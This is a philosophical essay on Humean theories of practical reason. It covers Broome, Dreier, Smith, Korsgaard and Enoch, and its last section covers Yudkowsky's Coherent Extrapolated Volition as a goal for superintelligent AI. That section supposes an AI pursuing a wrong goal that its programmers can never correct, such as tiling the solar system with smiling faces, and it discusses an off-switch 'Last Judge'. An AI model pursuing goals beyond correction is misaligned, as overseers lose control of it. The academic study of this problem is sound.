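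In Broome's example, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. When someone accuses him of having circular preferences, he explains that staying at home is cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. He therefore has four outcomes to rank, not three, and his ranking is transitive. From best to worst, the outcomes are staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, going to Rome, going mountaineering, and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering.

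The explanation is reasonable, but Maurice could have given one like it whatever he had chosen. Suppose he describes every outcome by both the option and the alternative available. Three options make three possible pairs, so there are now six outcomes, and each appears in only one choice. For instance, "home when Rome was available" is compared only with "Rome when home was available". His three preferences have no outcome in common, so they can't form a circle. If he gives a utility of 1 to each outcome he chose and 0 to each he rejected, his preferences are also complete and transitive.

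Redescribing options like this works for any set of pairwise choices, however strange. Someone who violates independence can often defend their choices in a similar way, by saying that losing a gamble brings a regret that missing out for other reasons does not. If people can always do this, no one's choices ever violate transitivity.

Broome considers two ways to prevent this. One is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to let Maurice distinguish outcomes as finely as he likes, but require him to be indifferent between them unless some difference justifies a preference. If avoiding cowardice is a good enough reason to treat the two ways of staying at home differently, Maurice's preferences are rational by either rule. If he says instead that he likes home only when the alternative's name begins with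 R, they presumably are not rational.

Both rules require judging which differences are worth caring about. A moderate Humean can't make that judgement, because she thinks people may prefer anything to anything as long as they are consistent. Mamou quotes Broome's conclusion that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

### Whether consistency needs a substantive limit

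James Dreier replied in 1996 that we can ask Maurice whether he cares about the distinction. If he has not noticed that his preferences go round in a circle, or does not care what he turns down, he is irrational. Dreier looks for evidence in how Maurice would compare going mountaineering with staying at home after turning down Rome. Maurice can never face this choice, because if mountaineering is on offer, staying at home means turning it down. But he can still have a view about which is better, and if he prefers staying at home after turning down Rome, what he turned down must matter to him.

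Mamou objects that this test misses other good explanations. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but she loves skiing and would happily go mountaineering. Her choices differ from his in their reason: she feels homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She needs to distinguish two ways of going to Rome, but her story doesn't imply that she prefers any way of staying at home to mountaineering. So she may fail Dreier's test even though her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's.

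Dreier could ask about every distinction instead of just this one, though Mamou thinks this would demand too much. With three options, a person would have to compare 15 pairs of finely described outcomes instead of 3, and with ten options, 4,005 instead of 45. But Maurice could settle many of these comparisons at once just by caring about whether he is a coward.

In 1991 Philip Pettit offered a related account, in which people want outcomes because of their properties. If John wants to see a film but knows that going will disappoint his mother, he is drawn to going because it would be entertaining and put off because it would be unkind. Pettit concludes that decision theory can't determine on its own which outcomes count as the same, and has to rely on our everyday understanding of people's motives. Mamou finds this reliance poorly supported, though he agrees that decision theory is incomplete.

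Mamou's own reply is that consistency conditions apply only after someone has described the options, and decision theorists assume that the description includes everything the person cares about. Maurice may say either that the list of three outcomes is complete, in which case he is irrational, or that he needs the list of four, in which case he is not, but not both. On this view, Broome expects decision theory to settle how to describe choices, which a separate theory should do.

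An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows how much people's choices can depend on how the options are described. They told people that a disease would probably kill 600. Most preferred a programme that would save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. But when the options were 400 people dying or a one-third chance that nobody would die, most took the chance. Decision theorists usually call this inconsistent, because 200 out of 600 people survive whether we say that 200 "will be saved" or that 400 "will die". Mamou points out that this assumes people care only about who lives and dies, and not about the difference between saving someone and not letting her die.

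Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory does not avoid the problem, even though in his theory the value of an option does not depend on how finely we divide it. Suppose staying at home is worth 8 to Maurice if he does not look like a coward and 2 if he does. If he thinks the two are equally likely, staying at home is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, whether or not we mention cowardice. But when someone has just offered to take him mountaineering, he knows that he will look like a coward if he stays at home, so staying is worth 2. We still need to know whether looking like a coward matters to him before we can say that his preferences are consistent.

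Mamou's division of labour explains why transitivity is not at fault, but it leaves Broome's question to the theory of description, where Mamou admits that an argument against Humeans might still succeed. Dreier's reply goes further, because it gives the Humean a limit she can accept. Maurice may use a distinction if he cares about it, whether or not it is worth caring about. A second man who makes the same choices but doesn't care what he turned down can't use that distinction, so his preferences are circular. Transitivity therefore rules out the second man's preferences, though we can't tell the two men apart from their choices alone.

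The Humean has to concede to Broome that no set of choices between pairs is irrational in itself. But the same is true of contradictions in speech. If someone says that it is raining and that it isn't, we can always suppose that he means two different places. The rule against contradiction still has content, but we need to know what he meant before we can apply it.

If choices can't settle whether someone cares about a distinction, the Humean also has to explain what caring about it is. Fehige has a suitable account. Roughly, something is dear to a person if the thought of it would please her when she represented it fully to herself, calmly and without distraction. The stronger the pleasure, the stronger the desire. So if Maurice pictures himself at home and finds the thought less pleasant when he adds that he refused to go mountaineering, he has a desire that distinguishes the two outcomes,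 and nobody has to judge whether that desire is a good one.

Rules about how to pursue ends therefore need some limit on which distinctions count, but what people actually care about can provide it. Broome can object that this is too lenient. A man who was truly delighted to stay at home whenever the alternative's name began with R would be rational by Dreier's standard, but many people will think he is not. They are judging his preference by its content, which a moderate Humean can't do.

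If they are right, Broome's rules would add a fixed ban on preferences based on trivial differences, such as first letters. Caligula could easily obey this ban, because his victims' suffering is not a trivial difference and the ban does not determine whether he should want more of it or less. But someone who accepts the ban can no longer object to a ban on cruelty merely because it rules out an end for its content.

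### Choosing a final end

The coherence conditions give no guidance to someone who wonders whether to take up a new final end. Schmidtz argues that a person can rationally choose a final end because choosing it serves an end she already has, even though she would not pursue the new end as a means. If he is right, a Humean can offer her some guidance.

Schmidtz gives the example of Kate, a teenager who wants a career but has no idea which one. She decides to become a surgeon. Later she pursues surgery for its own sake, but by choosing it she also achieved her earlier end of settling on a career. Schmidtz calls such an earlier end maieutic, from the Greek word for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other ends.

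Schmidtz denies that this makes Kate's career just a means, because her reason for choosing an end can differ from her reason for pursuing it. If she had become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to continue when she stopped wanting prestige. But if she chose surgery because she wanted to settle on a career, that wish is satisfied once she has settled on it, and she still has reason to operate because she now cares about surgery itself. Schmidtz adds that he may have nurtured his own love of writing partly because it would help his career, but that this does not mean he will stop wanting to write when he retires.

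This lets people criticise a choice of final ends without judging what the ends are worth in themselves. Kate would have chosen badly if she fainted at the sight of blood, since she could not have had the career she wanted. But the criticism still depends on ends she did not choose. Schmidtz's examples are survival and being good at what one does, which he thinks most people find themselves wanting. They can reject even these, but they need a reason to.

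This kind of criticism therefore doesn't apply to the chess player who could come to love gardening but sees no point in it, unless he also wants new interests or gardening would serve something else he wants. The method also doesn't favour kind ends over cruel ones. A young Caligula who wanted an occupation could choose torture because he was good at it, and then come to love it for its own sake.

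## Arguments that every rational agent must share some ends

Under Schmidtz's method, a young Caligula could choose torture. A philosopher who wants to fault that choice without first declaring torture worthless has to find an end that rationality requires. Michael Smith first looked for one by asking what all fully rational people would want, and later by asking what it takes to be a good agent. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must value humanity.

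### Smith's claim that rational desires converge

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith held that a person has reason to do whatever she would want herself to do in her actual circumstances if she were fully rational. He mostly accepted Williams's conditions for full rationality, which require that she have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones and deliberate correctly. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, notes that Smith also requires that she not be depressed or apathetic, and that she care whether her desires are coherent and justified as a whole.

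A Humean could accept most of this. But Smith also thought that a desire can't justify an action if it is arbitrary, meaning that someone else could lack it without making a mistake. He therefore required that every fully rational agent would share any desire that justifies an action. Smith (2024) explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that this has to include every possible agent, so agreement among actual people is not enough. Even if everyone alive wanted only to fill the world with pleasure, people who had started out with different desires might have agreed on something else. Although the theory ties reasons to desires, Sobel counts it as a kind of objectivism.

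Smith expected agreement because of how people justify their desires. Suppose a man wants his own children not to catch measles and is indifferent to other children. When someone asks why it matters, he says that measles is miserable. This is true for every child, so he has grounds for thinking other children's health desirable too. Smith held that it is incoherent to think something desirable and not want it, so the man should come to want it. As people test more of their desires in this way, they drop the ones they can't support. Smith thought that with enough time and good arguments, they would all reach the same beliefs about what is desirable, and therefore the same desires.

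But the man could reply that his children matter to him because they are his. Every parent could adopt that principle, and it fits his existing desires better. More general desires needn't be kinder either, since Caligula could want everyone to suffer.

### Tastes and ideals

One objection is that it seems absurd to expect all rational agents to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith replied that a person's tastes are part of her circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have reason to go to a bar that serves good wine. Fully rational agents could therefore all want the same thing for a person with given tastes, even if their own tastes differ.

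Sobel points out that this could make agreement too easy. If everyone wanted people to satisfy whatever preferences they had, Ben would agree that he should count grass if he were in Ann's position. Ben and Ann would still share no final end, and a Humean could accept the result.

To get more than this, Smith has to assume that rational agents have ideals as well as tastes. Sobel takes the distinction from Gibbard, whose dislike of spinach is a taste, since he is willing to eat it in any situation where he likes it. His wish not to be cruel is an ideal, since he wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be. For Smith's agreement to be complete, rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are only tastes and share all their ideals.

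Many ideals have nothing to do with morality. A woman might want to dress fashionably even if she later stopped caring about clothes, without thinking that people who dress badly are irrational. If Smith is right, becoming fully rational would either give everyone her ideal or make her lose it. The conditions about information and coherence don't explain why it would do either.

### Whether argument produces agreement

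Smith's evidence was that moral arguments have often ended in agreement, even on questions that once seemed deadlocked. Sobel answers that much of this agreement had other causes. People often used bad arguments, or addressed those who were in no position to object. Many also shared a moral education with their listeners, so they may only have discovered by arguing that they already agreed. To support Smith, we would need cases in which facts and logic led people from radically different cultures to agree, and even those cases would involve only human beings, not all rational agents.

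The blog post *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) defends Smith by comparing desires with a priori beliefs, such as those of mathematics, which we can justify without observation. It says we have just as much reason to expect agreement among fully coherent sets of desires as among fully coherent sets of these beliefs. But a proof can settle a disagreement about whether a number is prime, and coherence gives us no comparable proof that pleasure is better than agony, since Carol and Dan are equally coherent.

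Smith now says that his argument for agreement failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names allude to Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises and rejects them for reasons that satisfy him. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon bases morality on principles that people could agree to. To decide which philosopher reasons ideally, we need to know whose premises are credible. We can't define credible premises as those that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because Smith wanted to use agreement among ideal reasoners to establish what is desirable. In 1994 he tried to exclude people guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he could not identify them without assuming which conclusions were right.

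### If rational people would not agree

Smith's original theory implies that if rational agents would not agree on what to want, nobody has any normative reasons. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, because it would mean that a man who learned that some other rational agent wanted different things would no longer have a reason to avoid pain.

One of Smith's arguments for this consequence is that people could not disagree about reasons if each meant only "reasons for me". Sobel replies that two people can disagree about whether Ann has reason to count blades of grass. On a Humean view, the answer depends on what Ann would want after proper deliberation, and either of them may be wrong about that.

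Smith's other argument was that arbitrary desires can't justify anything. Sobel sees nothing wrong with a reason that depends on liking chocolate, even though a fully rational person might not like it. Smith has since accepted this about non-moral reasons, because it lets people decide for themselves how to live. He still thinks that moral reasons apply to everyone. If rational agents did not necessarily agree on some ends, there would be no such reasons, which would support an error theory, the view that all claims about moral obligation are false. An error theory about morality is much easier to believe than the claim that nobody has reason to avoid pain.

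### What an ideal agent would want

Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, describes a new way to reach what he calls the holy grail of moral philosophy, an argument that each of us would act morally if we responded rationally to our circumstances. Constitutivists try to derive reasons from what it is to be an agent. In *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, a lecture from 2018, Smith sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

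1. An agent can learn about the world and realise its desires, and it is a better agent the better it does both.
2. An ideal agent has these abilities as robustly as possible. She would keep them whatever she wanted and whatever the world was like.
3. Some desires set the two abilities against each other. Someone who wants, for its own sake, to believe that grass is red can't both satisfy this desire and know what colour grass is. An ideal agent therefore has a stronger desire not to interfere with her own knowledge.
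4. Her present desires could also damage her later abilities, so she has a strong desire not to interfere with her future self.
5. Abilities need upkeep, so she has a strong desire to develop and maintain them.
6. Other people can support or damage her abilities, much as she can support or damage those of her future self. Ideal agents therefore want to help everyone to have these abilities, and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
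7. A person has reason to do what her ideal self would want her to do, so everyone has reason to help and not to interfere.

The first step gives a standard for judging agents without making any moral assumption. In his 2024 paper, Smith compares agents to parasites. A parasite that feeds well off its host is good at being a parasite, whether or not we approve of parasites.

If the argument works, these two desires are fixed content. An ideal agent wants to help and not to interfere, and wants both for their own sakes, whatever desires she started with. Her other desires can vary, so the chess player can keep to his puzzles, and Ann can count grass when nobody needs her. But the two desires concern only people's ability to learn and to get what they want, so they make an ideal agent object to someone's pain only if it damages these abilities or the person wants to be rid of it.

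Wanting not to interfere is also different from wanting there to be as little interference as possible. Suppose a man of twenty expects that at forty he will gamble away the money he will need at sixty. If he wanted to minimise interference over his life, he might lock the money away now. Smith thinks an ideal agent would generally leave the decision to his forty-year-old self, if that self will be capable of self-control.

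### From one's own future to other people

The argument is weakest where it moves from an agent's own future to other people. If Ann damages her memory today, she will be a less capable agent tomorrow, so concern for her later self makes her own abilities more secure. Ben's desire to help Ann also makes her abilities more secure, but it doesn't follow that Ann must want to help Ben. Similarly, a parasite would feed more reliably if others on the same host left it some food, but leaving food for others does not itself make it a better parasite.

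Smith closes this gap by saying that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. If Ann can be ideal only when those around her want to help her, and they are ideal in the same way, then Ann must want to help them too. But this makes an agent's excellence depend on what she does for other agents, which is close to what he set out to prove.

In his 2024 paper, Smith offers a different defence by comparing theories of reasons. Suppose Ben stops wanting to leave Ann alone. On a Humean theory he may then have no reason to leave her alone, and his self-control will not protect her. On Smith's theory he still has that reason, and if he recognises it, he can make himself act on it. Smith illustrates self-control with a man who resists unhealthy food by imagining his mother's disappointment. He argues that even a Humean should prefer his theory, because it assumes nothing more mysterious than the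 Humean's and makes an ideal agent more secure in doing what she has most reason to do.

It is not clear why greater security should count in favour of a theory of reasons. A doctor could define a healthy person as one whose neighbours are also healthy. People who met this definition would probably fall ill less often, but that does not make it a better account of health.

### Bukoski's objections

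In *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, Bukoski (2016) questions several steps in Smith's argument. In *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, Lindeman answers three of Bukoski's objections, though she is not convinced that Smith's project succeeds.

One objection is that things with a function need not be good at preserving themselves. A good missile, for example, destroys itself when it hits its target. Lindeman replies that even a missile's guidance system has to last until its work is finished, and that an agent's work is never finished. Caring for a family, unlike telling a joke, is never complete. She thinks most of the things people want for their own sake are like this, so an agent's abilities have to last indefinitely.

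This answer fits most human lives, but fixed content has to cover every possible agent. A sculptor whose only final end is to complete one statue would want nothing else once she had finished it. Lindeman could say that the standard comes from what agents in general are for, so it still applies to an agent who has run out of desires. But the sculptor would then have to keep up her abilities with nothing left to use them for.

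Bukoski also denies that an agent is related to other people as she is to her future self, because her future self is the same person. Lindeman replies that Smith needs only two similarities: an agent can affect other people's abilities as well as her own future ones, and she depends on other people as well as on her past self. She might one day depend on anybody, so she can be sure of not damaging her own prospects only if she wants to help everyone and not to interfere with anyone.

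On this defence, an ideal agent has the desire to help because it protects her. A selfish person could try to protect herself with less effort by helping only those she is likely to need. Lindeman answers that even an agent with full information would not know the future, so she could not be certain whom she would need. But helping everyone is also risky. If an agent helps 1,000 strangers, and 10 of them later help her while 20 use their new abilities against her, she may end up less secure. Lindeman acknowledges that Smith has to deal with cases like this.

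Even if the policy were safe, that would show only that the agent does well to have the desire. She could still come to care about helping people for its own sake, as Kate came to care about surgery. So Lindeman's defence allows helping to be a final end, but it depends on the agent's interest in her own abilities.

Bukoski's third objection is that Smith uses "ideal" in two senses. An ideal agent may be an excellent example of an agent, or she may be the fully rational adviser whose wishes determine a person's reasons. Lindeman replies that an adviser should not depend on luck to be right about what is desirable. An adviser without the desire to protect her own knowledge could easily lose it, so a fully rational adviser needs that desire too. This is a good reply for an agent's concern for her own abilities, but it covers her concern for strangers only if Smith can justify extending the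 argument to other people.

By Smith's standard, Caligula is a defective agent even if he has made no factual mistake and has not contradicted himself. Smith adds that Caligula has a reason to stop because his ideal self would want him to, but this claim depends on the same disputed step.

Even if Smith is right, he admits that his argument leaves the weights of helping, not interfering and doing what one likes "extremely vague". He suggests that people could settle them partly by agreeing on social rules. *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism* argues more generally that nobody can derive determinate norms from agency, and that a view of agency that starts from isolated individuals can't explain why morality is social.

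### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

Korsgaard (1992) argues in *The Sources of Normativity* that a person needs a reason before she can act, because she can reflect on her impulses and ask whether to act on them. Korsgaard thinks reasons come from descriptions under which a person values herself. For example, a nurse has reason to stay until the end of her shift because she values being a nurse.

A nurse could stop thinking of herself as a nurse. But if she gave up every such description of herself, she would have no reasons left and could not act. She needs reasons because she is a reflective being, which is what Korsgaard means by her humanity. Korsgaard concludes that the nurse's humanity is the source of all her reasons, and that she must value it in order to act. Korsgaard then argues that if she must value humanity in herself, she must value it in other people too.

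One objection applies to Korsgaard's claim that a person must value her own humanity, before the argument turns to other people. A gin drinker's liking for gin gives her a reason to drink it, but she may wish she had never acquired the liking. So a person need not value the source of her reasons. Korsgaard could reply that the drinker can judge her liking only from some other point of view that she values, whereas nobody can step outside her own humanity to judge it. That shows that humanity is unavoidable, but not that a person must value it for its own sake. She can't value anything without oxygen either, and she need not value oxygen for its own sake.

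Even if the nurse must value her own humanity, an egoist can say that his humanity gives reasons only to him, and Ben's only to Ben. His principle of always promoting his own interests is consistent, and Korsgaard accepts that acting on a principle isn't enough to make someone moral. She argues that reasons are public, so that one person's reasons can also be reasons for another, much as words mean the same thing to different speakers. But a person can understand someone else's reason without gaining a reason to help, as when a goalkeeper understands why a striker has reason to shoot but has no reason to let the ball in.

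In the later paper *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard puts the point differently. When we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, and so worth pursuing, we express the value we place on ourselves. But the egoist can pursue his own comfort while thinking only that it is good for him. If he thought it was good absolutely, he could hardly deny that other people's comfort was good as well.

Korsgaard holds that humanity is an end in itself, and that valuing it is more a matter of respecting the people who have it than of producing some outcome. If all her steps worked, her argument would refute Caligula, because he could not torture anyone without denying a value he has to accept in order to act. If he can value his own humanity without valuing other people's, Korsgaard cannot even call him inconsistent.

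### Why care about being an agent?

Enoch's objection applies to both Smith's later argument and Korsgaard's. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), Enoch argues that even if every agent must have certain ends, someone could reply that he doesn't mind failing to be an agent. He is content to be a "shmagent", who is as much like an agent as possible but lacks those ends. *Constitutivism and Inescapable Agency* (2009) explains the objection by comparing agency to chess. Someone who systematically breaks the rules is not playing chess, but this matters only if she has a good enough reason to play, and the rules can't supply that reason.

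One answer is that agency is inescapable. A person can leave a chess game, but if she looks for reasons for or against remaining an agent, she is already acting as one. Enoch could respond that being unable to leave a game is different from having a reason to play it well. A prisoner forced to play chess every day might not care whether he won.

This objection is more damaging to Smith than to Korsgaard. Korsgaard claims that people must value humanity to act at all, so nobody who acts could opt out of valuing it. Smith derives the desires to help and not to interfere from *ideal* agency. Caligula lacks these desires, but he is still an agent, because he knows a great deal and gets much of what he wants. Even if he can't stop being an agent, it doesn't follow that he must try to be an ideal one.

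*Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism is Aristotelianism in new terminology. Aristotelians judge a living thing by the standards of its kind, as when we call a three-legged wolf defective. The comparison fits Smith's parasites well. It also makes Enoch's question harder to avoid, because Caligula may accept that he is a poor specimen and still ask why he should improve.

Paakkunainen (2018) gives a better answer than the appeal to inescapability. She argues that constitutivism does not depend on anyone having a reason to be an agent. Facts about agency could still explain what reasons agents have, just as facts about the human body explain why people need water, whether or not they have a reason to be human. Lindeman defends Smith along similar lines. Smith has a separate account of reasons, which says that a person's reasons depend on what their ideal self would want,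 so he need not show that anyone must care about agency.

In *Constitutivism*, Enoch examines Smith's version directly. According to Lindeman, he objects that if someone seriously wonders why she should care about the function of agency, telling her that this is what "reason" means does not help. Lindeman denies that Smith's answer is merely about words, since his account of reasons is a substantive theory with its own arguments. She seems right, but Humeans reject the part of the theory that gives Caligula a reason to stop, and they can do so without raising a general doubt about agency.

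A Humean should also be careful about relying on Enoch's question. *Rationality, Shmationality* applies the same challenge to attempts to base coherence requirements on what it is to be an agent or to have certain attitudes. The woman with circular preferences might say that she doesn't care about being coherent, and the money pump gives her no reason to change unless she cares about the money.

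## Extrapolating the values of a whole population

Smith and Korsgaard look for ends that every possible agent must have. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks only what the people alive today would agree on if they were wiser. He wanted a goal for a superintelligent AI, a machine far better than any human at achieving its aims. If its programmers chose the wrong goal, they might never be able to correct it.

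One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that learns to make people smile and then fills the solar system with tiny smiling faces. A list of moral principles would not be safe either, because the AI would ignore whatever the programmers had forgotten to include. He therefore wants the programmers to write a procedure that works out what human beings want, rather than choose the ends themselves. This procedure is only a starting point. If the extrapolated people would prefer a different procedure, or no such machine, the AI should replace itself or shut down.

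Yudkowsky's simplest case is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. He says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his volition is to have box B. Fred has made the same kind of mistake as the gin drinker with the glass of petrol, but the full proposal goes much further than correcting such mistakes.

### What each clause changes

Yudkowsky defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together". Knowing more adds facts, such as where the diamond is.

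Thinking faster improves people's reasoning. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week of thought, but he would still want the banana. Yudkowsky also uses "thought faster" to cover thinking smarter, perhaps with many more neurons, and a mind that has grown that much might lose interest in bananas. So this clause can also change final ends if the AI extrapolates far enough.

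Becoming more the people we wish we were means applying our own standards to our desires. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to protect Steve's other victims. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and has made up the justification. It would also find that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes one day to hate nobody. It could then work out that Fred would be horrified by his plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

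Fred loses this desire because he disowns hatred, so a man who approves of his own hatred could keep the same desire. The man who humiliates his colleagues might even wish he were less squeamish, and this clause would then make him crueller.

When people grow up together, they influence each other's desires. Yudkowsky doesn't want the AI to imagine each person making every decision alone in a padded cell. He hopes that including social life will capture the influences that make people nicer, and he suggests that the extrapolated people might choose to exclude other influences, such as the most appealing trash television. If they make that choice themselves, the resulting kindness is their own, rather than something the programmers added by including only the influences they approve of.

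Yudkowsky adds that the AI should extrapolate people's values in the way they would want. It would first work out whether Fred wants his hatred to count, and then what he wants. This could be circular if only a wiser Fred can say what wisdom is. Yudkowsky avoids this by starting with the actual Fred. The AI works out what he would mean by wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, extrapolates a Fred who is wiser in that sense, and then repeats the process. The result still depends on where Fred starts, and perhaps on the order of the steps.

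### Two kinds of extrapolation

The word "extrapolation" covers two different operations. The first infers a person's existing end from the means he has chosen, then finds a better means to it. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his helper gives him box B. The second develops a person's present ends into new ones.

Yudkowsky then poses a harder question. He imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks him what the code of a friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of education to answer. He would have to consider moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and he might reject much of what his people believe. Yudkowsky doubts that today's Fred would recognise the person he had become by the time he could answer.

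When Fred's helper infers an end Fred already has, Fred can check the result by opening box B and seeing a diamond. He has no comparable check on new ends. The educated Fred may be delighted with his new ends, but a different education might have given him others that delighted him just as much.

Rawls relies mostly on working back to ends a person already has. In his procedure, a person foresees how a career would change her desires and then decides whether to take it up, whereas in Yudkowsky's the changed person chooses. Rawls's plan is also for one life, while the educated Fred's wishes help decide what happens to everybody.

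### When the AI should act

Yudkowsky uses three measures, which he calls ad hoc, to decide how far to rely on an extrapolated wish. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. If there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, his wish has some spread. Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself, as when he would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he hadn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to his present self. He would readily accept a short-distance wish, might need years of education to appreciate a medium-distance one, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

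The two kinds of extrapolation can't be told apart by their distance. Teaching Fred why a certain chemical will cure his fever might take years, though he already wants to be well. Someone who has never tasted pineapple can easily understand that he would come to love it, even though this would be a new desire.

The AI should act only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and meet no strong disagreement. Yudkowsky says a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. He gives no formula, but suppose that 60 people in a village of 100 vaguely want a new road and 10 desperately want to save the wood it would destroy. If each vague wish counts for 0.5 and each desperate one for 4, the road scores 30 and the wood 40.

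Yudkowsky also makes it easier to prevent things than to bring them about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. He doubts that this would justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but thinks it would probably justify stopping them from destroying existing cheesecakes. This caution is attractive, but the programmers have chosen it. Someone who thinks that failing to cure a disease is as bad as causing one would give equal weight to wishes to prevent things and wishes to bring them about.

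Within two days of writing these rules, Yudkowsky worried that if every change needed a compromise, people might never escape the programmers' first mistakes. He thought a strong enough majority should perhaps be able to rewrite the procedure completely, so he moved the rules about agreement to a later stage and would include them at the start only if they didn't get in the way. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary of the proposal, keeps the idea that the AI should act to the extent that most existing humans would want the same things. For example, nearly all of them might want the AI not to turn them into paperclips.

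### Replacing two people out of three

A population of three is enough to test whether this procedure has fixed content. Suppose that after extrapolation Ben still wants friendship for its own sake, Grace still wants friendship and music, and Hugo still wants friendship and scientific knowledge. In a second population, Grace and Hugo are replaced by Ann and Abe, who both want only to count blades of grass.

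| Population | Final ends after extrapolation | Shared by all three | Shared by at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, Grace and Hugo | Friendship; friendship and music; friendship and science | Friendship | Friendship |
| Ben, Ann and Abe | Friendship; counting grass; counting grass | None | Counting grass |

The procedure is the same in both rows, but the second result doesn't include friendship. If the AI needs only a majority of the second population to agree, it plants lawns. If it needs all three to agree, it has no final end to promote, although it could still keep everyone alive, which they all need.

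Adding a person to the population can shorten the list of ends that everyone shares but never lengthen it. If the population included every agent the theory admits, only fixed content would remain. Yudkowsky includes only living humans, so he can expect a much longer list.

The calculation assumes that the AI extrapolates each person separately. If the three grow up together, Ann might learn to love Ben's company, or Ben might take up grass-counting. Whether Ben still wants friendship may then depend on his companions, which makes the result depend even more on the population.

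Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect real people to agree. Many quarrels rest on factual mistakes, or on impulses people would rather not have. He also thinks hatreds tend to cancel out while kindness adds up. If 50 people want to ruin another 50, who want to ruin them in return, each proposal has 50 people for and 50 against. Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other.

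This works when the two sides are about equal, but if 80 people hate the same 20, their hatred adds up just as love does.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, doubt that ideal conditions would lead people to agree. They describe an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would settle on a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They suggest that a theory of AI safety can likewise do without assuming convergence.

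Their evidence is that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. For example, people disagree about whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need, or rewards for effort. That makes convergence look less likely, but nobody has observed people under anything close to ideal conditions. Leibo and colleagues also decline to assume that people would converge on facts. Their argument doesn't depend on this, since Fred and his neighbours can agree that the diamond is in box B and still want to do different things with it.

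They name Yudkowsky as someone who relies on the axiom, which is only partly fair. His AI needs some agreement to act, but he accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent, and he thinks there is probably no single grand moral theory for everyone to find. He does rely on extrapolation when he lets the extrapolated wish overrule what people want now.

Leibo and colleagues ask how people who disagree can live together, rather than looking for a single set of human values. Members of a parliament, for example, can pass laws without sharing many values, as long as they follow its rules. Leibo and colleagues therefore argue that different communities should be able to shape the AI systems they use, within wider limits, and that no single authority should control all of these systems.

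Leibo and colleagues call stable coexistence a precondition for flourishing, and to that extent it is a means. Ben and Ann both have reason to want peace, because neither can do much in a civil war. But if someone would rather fight than let his neighbours practise their religion, the limits that protect them restrict his ends. A better understanding of how to achieve those ends need not make him accept those limits.

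### Leaving everything to the extrapolated wish

Yudkowsky considers what would happen if only 20 per cent of people were nice, or would become nice after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent might vote for a rule that lets anyone with a computer do whatever they like with it, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. The selfish majority would lose nothing under this rule. They might also vote to exclude the nice minority from any further decisions. He calls this "a real possibility".

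Rawls does not face this problem in the same form, because he has separate principles of justice. Yudkowsky has no such principles, so the extrapolated wish has to determine both what people want and which wants may count. The victims are therefore protected only if enough people side with them, or if those who do feel strongly enough.

Yudkowsky declines to add a bill of rights, because he thinks that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three of them wrong. He also asks how the AI could learn about a right except from the people who believe in it. The extrapolated majority can add rights if they would want them, and he guesses that they will.

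That is a good argument for being humble about which rights to include, but it doesn't make the procedure neutral. Yudkowsky admits that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. Programmers who let a majority decide whether to allow torture are also choosing to give some people power over others.

He does allow one safeguard, a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off but not change the result. If the judge switched it off, the programmers might try again with a different starting point. He would permit about three attempts, since anyone who kept trying until he liked the answer would be choosing it himself. For a different starting point, he suggests extrapolating an idealised typical human being with an initial push towards altruism. Any concern for others that resulted from that push would come from the programmers.

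Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, complain that the proposal is "volitional all the way down", because the only test of the right answer is what humanity would want. They add a minimum standard that no wish, even an extrapolated one, can override. An AI should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, and should always be accurate, honest and lawful. If it can't help within these limits, it should refuse.

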